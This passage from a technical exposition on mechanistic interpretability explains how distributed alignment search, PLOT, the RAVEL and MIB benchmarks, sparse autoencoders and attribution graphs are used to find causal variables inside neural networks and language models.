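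Geiger and colleagues make the same point with a version of the toy network that stores two facts, $p$ and $q$, along tilted axes and checks whether both are true. The hidden neurons hold $0.94p - 0.34q$ and $0.34p + 0.94q$, and the answer is True if their sum is above 1.8. With $p = 0, q = 1$ as the base input and $p = q = 1$ as the source, copying $p$ from the source should change the answer from False to True. Replacing the first neuron's value with its source value makes the sum 1.54, and doing the same with only the second makes it 0.94, so the answer stays False. Rotating by 20 degrees undoes the tilt, so that one coordinate equals $p$. Swapping that coordinate raises the sum to 1.88, which changes the answer to True.

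A rotation can separate two variables in this way only if the network encodes them along perpendicular directions. If the neurons held $A$ and $A + B$, no orthogonal matrix could place $A$ and $B$ on separate coordinates, even though both could still be computed from the layer. The general definition of a distributed intervention allows any invertible map, but the experiments use rotations because they are much easier to learn.

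### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer of the network, and a number of coordinates $k$ for each high-level variable.
2. The high-level model supplies the training data. Each case consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the answer that the high-level model gives after the corresponding swap.
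3. DAS starts with an arbitrary orthogonal matrix $R$ of the same width as the layer. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
4. The network processes the base $b$ and the source $s$, and DAS multiplies the layer's activations, $h(b)$ and $h(s)$, by $R$.
5. DAS overwrites the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base activations with those of the source. A second variable, if there is one, uses the next $k$ coordinates and can have its own source.
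6. DAS rotates the result back, and the later layers compute an output from it.
7. If the output differs from the high-level model's answer, gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the difference.

For a single variable, steps 4 to 6 replace the layer's activations with

$$\tilde h = R^{\top}\big((I - P)\,R\,h(b) + P\,R\,h(s)\big),$$

where $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. Let $p_R(\cdot \mid b, s)$ be the probabilities that the network then gives to the possible answers, and let $H(b, s)$ be the high-level model's answer. The loss that DAS minimises is the cross-entropy between them:

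$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(p_R(\cdot \mid b, s),\, H(b, s)\big) = -\sum_{b,\,s} \log p_R\big(H(b, s) \mid b, s\big).$$

A case adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. DAS can't maximise IIA directly, because a tiny change in $R$ usually leaves every answer the same and so provides no gradient. Researchers compute IIA afterwards, using the learned rotation.

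For the model with both equalities, some training cases swap one variable and others swap both, taking $A$ from one source and $B$ from another. This matters because a rotation that works well for $A$ could still disturb $B$. Gradient descent doesn't choose the layer or $k$, so researchers have to repeat the search for each combination they try.

### The equalities in the first layer

The table gives the IIA that Geiger and colleagues report. In the two DAS columns, each variable has half of the layer's coordinates. The last two columns come from groups of whole neurons.

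| High-level model | Layer | DAS, 16 neurons | DAS, 32 neurons | Best window of neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| | 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| | 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Left equality only | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | 2 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
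| First object | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| | 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

True and False are equally common in the data, so a swap with no effect scores about 0.5. The result for both equalities in the first layer is very strong compared with that baseline. Smaller subspaces also do well in the 16-neuron network, scoring 0.88 with one coordinate per variable and 0.97 with two.

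A single layer can be enough to compare two objects. In the network that outputs the larger of two numbers, the activations of two neurons add up to $|a - b|$, which is zero only if the numbers are equal. Equality can therefore be read along a direction in the first layer, although no single neuron represents it.

By the third layer, the network has probably merged the two equalities into its final answer. A swap that copies only the source's final answer gives the right result for $A$ exactly when the base and the source have the same $B$, which is half the time.

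The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. This is little cause for worry because the rotation has only 120 free parameters in the 16-neuron network and 496 in the larger one, against 640,000 training pairs for each high-level model. When Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own 16-neuron network, DAS averaged 0.997 on separate test pairs.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights. Its accuracy stayed at chance in small networks and rose above chance only when the hidden layer was far wider than the 16 inputs. Restricting DAS to rotations affects the results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first layer's advantage on this task disappears with more powerful non-linear maps.

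A low score from DAS is weaker evidence than a high one. In the 16-neuron network, the left equality alone scores 0.90, but the model with both equalities scores 1.00 with the same number of coordinates for $A$. If both scores come from the same trained network, the rotation that DAS found for the pair would also work almost perfectly for $A$ alone, so DAS must have stopped at a worse rotation when it searched for $A$ alone.

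### An equality or two stored objects?

$A$ could get a perfect score even if the first layer only stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ for a later layer to compare. The chance-level scores for the first object are already evidence against this. To test it more directly, Geiger and colleagues kept the rotation they had found for the left equality and trained a second rotation within its subspace to look for a smaller part that carried $x_1$. The IIA was 0.50 or 0.51. They conclude that the network encodes the relation rather than just storing the objects.

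The same test gave a different result on BERT, which has 768 neurons per token in each layer and had been further trained to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", and a negation reverses the direction of entailment. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But this subspace stored the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. A second rotation inside it found a part that carried the identity of one word, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98.

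The entailment variable is still a valid description of BERT under these swaps, just as the intermediate sum was for the adding network that only copied $x$ and $y$. But the score of 1.00 doesn't mean that BERT had compared the words by layer 9.

### How strong is the neuron-level baseline?

The two-neuron example shows that grouping whole neurons can fail. The evidence on whether it fails in the trained equality network is in the last two columns of the table, and it is weaker than it looks.

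The "window" search tried only groups of neurons that are adjacent in the layer's numbering. That numbering is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the neurons that encode $A$ to be adjacent. In the timing comparison, the search covered 32 windows in 31 seconds, while DAS took 502 seconds. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16, and testing them all at roughly a second each would take 19 years.

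The paper reports the same nine window scores, to two decimal places, for the equality network and for BERT. The two networks and their tasks are very different, so one row is probably a copying mistake.

The other baseline starts from the learned rotation and matches each rotated coordinate to the neuron that contributes most to it, using each neuron once. This rounds the DAS solution to whole neurons, so it could miss a better group of neurons. Although the table is good evidence that a rotation works, it is therefore fairly poor evidence that no group of whole neurons would.

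### From whole vectors to a language model

Earlier searches were much coarser. In the 2021 study of natural-language inference, Geiger and colleagues looked for 14 high-level variables in 11 layers of BERT. They tested entire hidden vectors as groups, each containing all the neurons for one token in one layer. For a variable describing two noun phrases, they tried the vectors above the words in those phrases and above two special tokens. For instance, the best match for the relation between the object noun phrases was the fourth-layer vector above the adjective in the first sentence's object.

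Even this restricted search took an average of 1.15 hours for each variable and layer, or about 177 hours in all. It also couldn't separate two variables that share a vector, since swapping the vector replaces both. This second limitation may be one reason the high-level models held only on subsets of the examples.

The study also provides only limited evidence that networks learn such variables unaided. Besides whole sentences, the training data contained pairs of phrases labelled with the relation between them, and these relations are the values of the intermediate variables. Without these extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%.

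DAS made it possible to search inside a vector, but the researcher still had to choose $k$. In a layer with 1,024 neurons, a complete search would require 1,024 separate runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns where each variable's block of coordinates begins and ends. For a block with boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

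$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The swap then mixes the two runs, giving $M_i$ of the weight to the source and $1 - M_i$ to the base. During training, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so each weight approaches 0 or 1 and the mixture becomes an ordinary swap.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item "costs between [1.30] and [8.55] dollars", with different limits each time, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

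| High-level model | What its intermediate variables record | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits themselves | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

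The two models that check boundaries clearly fit better, particularly relative to the random rotations. As with the equalities, they are not really alternatives, because the first is the second with one variable left out. The highest score is above Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error Alpaca would otherwise make. Each score is the best across several layers, several token positions and three training runs, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

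The tests on new prompts are more convincing. The researchers learned a rotation for the left boundary using prompts with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, and tested it on prompts with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 for the original limits and 0.95 for the new ones. For the model with both boundaries, the highest IIA fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they either put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". A rotation that only fit quirks of the original prompts would probably have scored much lower after these changes.

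Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on a copy of the model with random weights, barely more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. It also found a subspace that made the random model output "dog" and "give". The random model's IIA dropped to zero on all the changed prompts.

The variables were also fairly compact, each needing only 5–10% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions in successful runs. They were clearest around layer 10, shortly after the price in the prompt, and the researchers think later layers copy the result from there to the last token. These results don't establish that Alpaca normally uses exactly the subspace the search found, because a learned subspace can pass the test through a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use.

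### Matching effects instead of learning rotations

Boundless DAS still trains a rotation for every location it examines. PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, first measures how each candidate group affects the output, then looks for groups whose effects resemble those of a high-level variable.

In the equality network, the candidates are the 48 individual hidden neurons. PLOT swaps each neuron alone on 1,000 pairs of inputs and lists the resulting changes in the output probabilities. It makes corresponding lists for $A$ and $B$ from the high-level model. A neuron that helps encode $A$ should tend to affect the output on the same pairs as $A$.

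PLOT matches the lists using optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. $A$ and $B$ each have an equal amount of mass to distribute among the neurons, and sending mass to a neuron costs more the further its list is from the variable's own. The solution gives every neuron a weight for each variable. For $A$, PLOT keeps the $K$ neurons with the largest weights, rescales these weights $w_j$ to add up to 1, and changes each neuron by

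$$h_j \leftarrow h_j(b) + \lambda\, w_j\,\big(h_j(s) - h_j(b)\big).$$

When $\lambda w_j = 1$, the neuron takes its source value, as in an ordinary swap. A smaller product moves the neuron only part of the way to its source value, and a larger one overshoots. PLOT tries a range of values for $K$ and $\lambda$ and keeps the combination with the highest IIA.

Over ten random seeds, PLOT's average IIA on the equality task was 0.993, against 0.997 for DAS. PLOT took about 4 seconds, compared with 184 for a DAS search over three layers and 16 subspace sizes. The variable changed in half of the test pairs. PLOT scored 0.992 on that half, where a group of neurons with no effect on the output would score close to zero.

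So groups of whole neurons can work very well on this task. In the one run that Chang and colleagues describe in detail, PLOT used six neurons with $\lambda = 6$ for $A$ and five with $\lambda = 5$ for $B$. The average value of $\lambda w_j$ was therefore 1, as in an ordinary swap, although individual neurons could move more or less than that. PLOT has an advantage over the window search because it can choose any neurons from any layer and adjust how far each one moves. It was also tested on different networks from those in the 2023 paper, and separately trained networks may mix $A$ and $B$ to different degrees.

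A harder task provides better evidence for rotations. A recurrent network with 16 neurons has to add two four-bit numbers, which it reads one position at a time. The high-level variables are the carries. PLOT reached an IIA of only 0.77 to 0.79 with whole neurons or blocks of them, but 0.90 to 0.94 with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. DAS reached 0.99.

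PLOT can also narrow the search for DAS. It first compares whole layers (or, in the recurrent network, whole time steps) and picks the most promising one for each variable. DAS then learns a rotation only there. On addition, this cut the running time from 55 seconds to 15 with no loss of accuracy. Chang and colleagues also tried it on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, using multiple-choice questions. The high-level variables were the position of the right answer and its letter. A full DAS search took about 510 minutes and had an average IIA of 0.896, while the guided search took 25 minutes and scored 0.875. Nearly all of the loss was on the position variable. For the letter, PLOT with principal components and no learned rotation scored 0.958, compared with 0.870 for full DAS.

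## City attributes in language models: one variable changed, the others left alone

The equality network has only two variables to separate, but a language model's activation vector for the name "Paris" may carry the city's country, continent, language and much else. If a group of neurons or features in that vector stands for the country, swapping the group should change the model's answer about the country but not its other answers. A test therefore has to include questions about the attributes that should stay the same.

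Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark for testing whether one attribute can be changed without changing the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of its 3,552 cities, it lists the country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Some of its 150 prompt templates for cities are ordinary sentences ("Paris is in the continent of"), and others are fragments of structured data with a blank to fill in. Further source inputs come from Wikipedia sentences that mention a city without prompting for any of its attributes.

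Researchers can look for where a model stores a fact only if the model can recall it, so they tested Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates where it did best. It answered 97.1% of these questions correctly. The researchers then tested each method on cities left out of the method's training data and, separately, on new prompt templates.

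### Swapping one attribute of Paris

Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the country of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter copies the country group (some of the neurons, or some of the coordinates after a DAS rotation) from the activation vector at the last token of "Tokyo" into the same layer's vector at the last token of "Paris".

The model should then answer "Japan". With the base prompt "People in Paris speak", the same swap should still give "French". The table shows the correct answers in RAVEL for swaps of different attributes, and what would happen if the experimenter swapped everything.

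| Question about Paris | No swap | Country swapped | Continent swapped | Language swapped | Everything swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country? | France | Japan | France | France | Japan |
| Continent? | Europe | Europe | Asia | Europe | Asia |
| Language? | French | French | French | Japanese | Japanese |

The test needs combinations that no real city has, such as being in both Japan and Europe. If the source were Madrid, the correct continent would be Europe whether or not the swap had moved the continent along with the country, so the test could not distinguish the two cases.

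### Scores for cause and isolation

RAVEL gives a group $F$ two scores for an attribute $A$. Let $\hat B_F(b, s)$ be the model's answer to a question about attribute $B$ of the base city $b$ after $F$ takes its value from the source city $s$. Let $B(b)$ and $B(s)$ be the right answers for the two cities, and let $n$ be the number of attributes. The scores are

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat A_F(b,s) = A(s)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr\big[\hat B_F(b,s) = B(b)\big].$$

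The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model outputs the source city's value for $A$. The isolation score is the share after which it still outputs the base city's value, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score, which RAVEL calls "Disentangle", is the average of the two.

A swap with no effect has perfect isolation but never changes the intended answer, and a swap that transfers everything does the opposite. Both score about 50%, so that is the figure to beat. (Pairs of cities that share a value raise it a little, and the model's own mistakes lower it.)

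A high combined score can also hide a failure on one attribute. Suppose intervening on a country group always changed the language too, but never changed the other four attributes. The group's isolation score would still be 80%, and with a perfect cause score its combined score would be 90%.

### How the methods compared

The methods differ in how they divide the vector and in how they choose the group. For whole neurons, the researchers trained a mask that gives each neuron a weight for how much of its source value to use, and training pushes these weights towards 0 or 1. A linear probe picks out the subspace that a linear classifier uses to predict the attribute. Principal components and sparse autoencoder features are found without using information about the attributes, so the researchers trained a classifier on them and swapped the ones it relied on.

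The table gives the results for unseen entities, in percent. "Multi-task" means that training also included questions about the attributes that should not change.

| Method | Cities: cause | Cities: isolation | Cities: combined | All five entity types: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | – | 40.5 |
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Autoencoder features | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
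| Linear probe | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Neurons | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Neurons, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

Averaged over all entity types, the probe and the autoencoder features do no better than a swap with no effect. The autoencoder's isolation on cities is high partly because it changes very little. For language, its isolation was 92%, but it produced the source city's language only 5% of the time.

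The probe results are another example of information that is easy to read from a model's activations but that the model doesn't necessarily use. Linear probes on layer 7 correctly predicted the continent of unseen cities 96% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the continent subspace found by their probe-based method, the model gave the source city's continent only 21% of the time. They ran the swaps at layer 16, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same activations, but the gap is large.

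The comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders. Only the masks and DAS were trained on the results of swaps, while a classifier chose the autoencoder features based on how well they predicted the attribute. A low autoencoder score could therefore mean that the features were bad or that the classifier chose the wrong ones.

### Why training on several attributes helps

Ordinary DAS trains only on questions about the attribute it is looking for, so a group that also carries other attributes can do just as well. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, the first for country and the second for language, with Paris at (0, 0) and Tokyo at (1, 1). Copying Tokyo's first coordinate into Paris gives (1, 0), which changes only the country. Copying along the diagonal gives (1, 1), which changes the language too, because the two cities differ only along the diagonal.

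Both swaps change the country to Japan. If country and language change together in all the training pairs, ordinary DAS does not favor the first swap over the second. A question about the language distinguishes them, because the answer stays French only after the first swap.

Multi-task DAS adds such questions to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Iso}}(B).$$

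Each term is a cross-entropy, as in ordinary DAS. The target is the source city's value for $A$ in the first term and the base city's value for $B$ in each of the others. For the country group, this loss raised the isolation score from 30% to 83% but lowered the cause score from 84% to 66%.

Multi-task training and rotation each help more when combined. On cities, using DAS instead of a mask over whole neurons adds 5.3 points to the combined score, training the neuron mask on several attributes adds 5.0, and doing both adds 16.6. This is probably because a neuron mask cannot isolate an attribute that shares its neurons with others, however it is trained.

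The combined score slightly overstates how well multi-task DAS works, and its country and language groups are at best approximate variables. The country group still fails to produce the source city's country about a third of the time. With new prompt templates, the language group had an isolation score of 90% but a cause score of only 20%, so its high isolation came largely from not changing the language.

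The results also depended on the layer. In the earliest layers, the country groups that multi-task DAS found did not generalize to unseen cities. Between layers 8 and 16, the isolation score for country rose from about 0.5 to 0.8, and the combined score was highest at layer 16, halfway through the model.

### Linked facts and shared encodings

A city's country nearly always determines its continent. Someone might therefore object that changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia, and that RAVEL is wrong to count "Europe" as the right answer.

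Whether the objection is correct depends on the high-level model. RAVEL's scoring assumes that the city's name determines each attribute separately, so changing the country should leave the continent alone. Another high-level model could compute the continent from the country, so that setting Paris's country to Japan would also change its continent to Asia. In a network that worked this way, a group that captured the country perfectly could still get a poor isolation score.

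This kind of dependence goes only one way, since changing the continent should not change the country in either model. When two variables share an encoding, changing either one can disturb the other, as with the two neurons that each held a mixture of $A$ and $B$.

The results for Llama 2 suggest that the logical link between attributes such as country and continent isn't the main cause of unwanted changes. With ordinary DAS, a swap aimed at any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the timezone. Swapping the continent group changed the timezone answer 62% of the time. Some of this overlap comes from wording, because many timezone answers begin with a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects. If later layers always computed the continent from the country group, swapping that group couldn't reliably change the country without also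 changing the continent.

Two other pairs of attributes remained hard to separate: country and language, and latitude and longitude. Neither attribute in either pair logically determines the other. Huang and colleagues even chose latitude and longitude as an example of weakly correlated attributes, though the answers to both are plain numbers. All five supervised methods had difficulty with these pairs, which is fairly good evidence that the difficulty comes from how the model encodes the attributes. But all five use either whole neurons or linear subspaces, so a non-linear method might still separate them.

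Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether a city's country could be changed without changing its continent. GPT-2 small is a much weaker model than Llama 2, so they put five worked examples in each prompt and used only 40 cities, all with single-token names. In layer 1, DAS found a country group that, when swapped, gave the right country 94% of the time and kept the right continent 93% of the time. So the model can encode two logically linked attributes separately. The training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, so the result may not hold for other cities.

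Whole neurons had a combined score of 71% in the same layer, but this may mean very little. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons, and the continent was right only 46% of the time. To change the continent, it swapped 12%, and the continent was right 48% of the time. If almost half the pairs of cities share a continent, these results are close to those of swapping every neuron in the first case and none in the second.

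Of the four public autoencoders the researchers tested, one roughly matched the neurons and the other three did worse. Reconstruction error was part of the problem. Replacing a layer-1 vector with an autoencoder's reconstruction, without swapping anything, reduced the model's accuracy on the cities to 95% with the best autoencoder and to 1% or less with the worst.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

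*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes part of RAVEL in a broader benchmark of methods for studying how language models work internally. One of its two tracks tests how well a method can find a given high-level variable. The researchers tried the city questions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions that the model answered correctly without intervention.

The benchmark is fairer to autoencoders than the original RAVEL experiments, because it trains the same kind of mask to choose among neurons, principal components and autoencoder features. It uses IIA as its score. The variables for cities are country, continent and language. Half of the test questions ask about the attribute that the experimenter swaps and half ask about a different one, so a swap with no effect again scores about 50%. The masks and DAS train on the same measure, so training also rewards isolation.

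Two other tasks use multiple-choice questions. One gives the answer in the prompt (the text says that a box is brown and then asks for its colour), and the other, ARC Easy, contains school science questions. As in PLOT's test on Gemma, the variables are the position of the right option and its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the source prompt, and the base prompt labels its options with different letters. Swapping in the source's position should produce the fourth letter in the base's list, while swapping in the source's letter should produce that letter.

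The table gives the IIA in the best layer, in percent, with Gemma first and Llama second.

| Variable | Whole vector | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 62 / 62 | 71 / 80 | 70 / 74 | 72 / 72 | 85 / 83 |
| City: country | 57 / 53 | 65 / 59 | 53 / 54 | 56 / 57 | 67 / 64 |
| City: language | 56 / 57 | 58 / 64 | 56 / 57 | 59 / 57 | 70 / 70 |
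| Colour questions: position | 77 / 68 | 84 / 73 | 81 / 74 | 65 / 65 | 93 / 91 |
| Colour questions: letter | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 96 / 99 | 90 / 99 | 97 / 100 |
| Science questions: position | 74 / 72 | 80 / 82 | 81 / 83 | 70 / 67 | 88 / 84 |
| Science questions: letter | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 89 / 94 | 94 / 99 |

Autoencoder features did better than neurons in only two of the 14 comparisons, both on cities in Gemma and both by one point. When Mueller and colleagues averaged over layers instead of taking the best one, neurons did better every time. For the position of the correct option, using autoencoder features worked less well than swapping the whole vector.

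The multiple-choice results provide less evidence about entanglement than the city results. Swapping the whole vector works perfectly for the letter because some layer contains the letter and nothing else that affects the answer. In Qwen-2.5, a model with half a billion parameters, the same swap scored 99% for both the position and the letter in the colour questions. A method can do well on these variables by finding the right layer, but the three city attributes share the same vector, so a method has to separate them.

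DAS did best on every city attribute, but for country it beat the whole vector by only about ten points, which is weak evidence for a clean country variable in either model. DAS also had slightly lower error than the other methods on a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small. No method did well on the carry digit in two-digit addition.

Later papers on autoencoders often use a version of RAVEL from SAEBench, a collection of tests for autoencoders. This version was written for Gemma-2-2B and, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), scores pairs of a target attribute and a distractor. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports one set of results with an average cause score of 0.70, an isolation score of 0.74 and a combined score of 0.72. The combined score varied by about 0.01 between training runs and the other two by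 about 0.02, so small differences between autoencoders are probably noise. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the tests differ.

Improving autoencoder features in other ways does not necessarily raise their RAVEL score. *C²R* (2026) describes a change to training that reduces two known faults: splitting one concept among several features, and having a specific feature cover some of the cases that a general one should. An autoencoder trained this way scored about the same on RAVEL as an ordinary one.

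### Regions and non-linear maps

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own centre and ten directions, whereas an autoencoder describes every activation with the same list of directions. The method learns the regions without information about the attributes, and a mask then determines which parts to swap.

On the benchmark's city questions, Shafran and colleagues' method scored 86% for continent, 64% for language and 60% for country in Gemma, and 82%, 67% and 63% in Llama. It beat autoencoder features in all six cases and neurons in five, and for continent it slightly outscored DAS. The smallest differences may not mean much, because Shafran and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the benchmark paper and tested their own on the validation data. Still, the results suggest that features learned without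 labels need not perform as poorly as autoencoder features do.

In Gemma, the centres alone did about as well as the full method on city attributes, so these attributes seem to depend mainly on which region the activation is in. In the colour questions, using only the centres cut the score for the position of the correct option from 80% to 39%.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended DAS in *HyperDAS* by training a second network to choose the token position and construct the subspace for a requested attribute. They reported the best results so far on RAVEL with Llama 3 8B. They acknowledge that a method this powerful might add information to the model instead of finding what is already there, and describe design choices meant to prevent this.

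The same concern applies to the largest gains on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two non-linear extensions of DAS that one team submitted to a competition. In Llama 3.1, the simpler one scored 89% for continent (compared with 83% for DAS), 79% for country (64%) and 79% for language (70%). So some of the apparent entanglement between country and language may come from DAS allowing only linear subspaces.

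The extensions may themselves have learned to compute the attributes. A few results are weak evidence against this. The more flexible extension did no better on cities than the simpler one, and the simpler one did no better than DAS on the carry digit. Arad and colleagues say more controls are needed before concluding that these methods found variables the model itself uses.

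## Groups of sparse autoencoder features in language models

In the city tests, a trained mask or a classifier was used to select which autoencoder features to swap, and the results were mostly no better than with whole neurons. Researchers who want to trace a whole computation, from prompt to answer, often group features by hand instead. The best-known example is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

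A person would recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A network could take the same two steps, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. A high-level model of the two-step method needs a variable for the state, so the researchers looked for a group of features that could represent the state.

### From features to groups

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of a layer's neurons from the layer's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can help reproduce the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

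Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that only approximates Haiku. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms to correct for the difference. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and hold them fixed.

With these adjustments, the computation on a single prompt is easy to trace. The direct effect of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for that prompt. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these effects as arrows. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows even after its unimportant parts are removed.

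To make the Dallas graph readable, Lindsey and colleagues looked at examples of text on which each feature fires and sorted related features into groups, which they call supernodes. Some groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", represent things in the prompt or facts about them. Others, such as "say a capital" and "say Austin", raise the probability of particular next words. In the diagram, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". The researchers also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps.

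Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar words, or have similar arrows in the graph, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later features. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

### Suppressing and replacing the groups

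The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups in Haiku itself. They chose the groups and labels before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

The researchers first suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku's completions were no longer capitals.

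They then replaced one state with another. They found a group of "California" features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the suppression results, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but few would make it name the capital of California.

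The replacement test resembles an interchange intervention but is less strict. Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to suppress one group and activate the other, rather than copying the exact values from the Oakland run. They needed larger activations when the new features did not represent a US state. They also report individual examples rather than an IIA score over many pairs, and say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

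Some of the effects on other groups also had to agree with the graph. The experiments hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so an effect on a feature before that layer can only be the direct effect the graph already shows. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in Haiku's output.

Suppressing a group by multiplying all its activations by the same number also can't show whether the group's effect depends on how the total activation is divided among its features. As an invented example, suppose the "Texas" group has two features whose weights on "say Austin" are 2 and 1. If their activations are 3 and 1, the group's effect is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, and multiplying both activations by −1 changes it to −7. On another prompt the activations might be 1 and 3, which gives the same total of 4 but an effect of 5. A test that always keeps the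 activations in a ratio of 3 to 1 can't detect this difference. Similarly, a trial of a single drug couldn't show that total cholesterol has no single effect on the heart.

Requiring all members of a group to have effects of the same sign rules out the worst cases, in which two members cancel out. But the total is enough only if the members have equal weights. The weighted sum $2a_1 + a_2$ would work better here, provided everything else that depends on the group uses the two features in the same proportion.

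The effects of suppressing features can also be hard to predict exactly. In another of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku calculates 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if Haiku had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91. The groups clearly separate the last digit from the rough size of the sum, but researchers can't reliably use them to predict the new digit.

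### Split features and absorbed features

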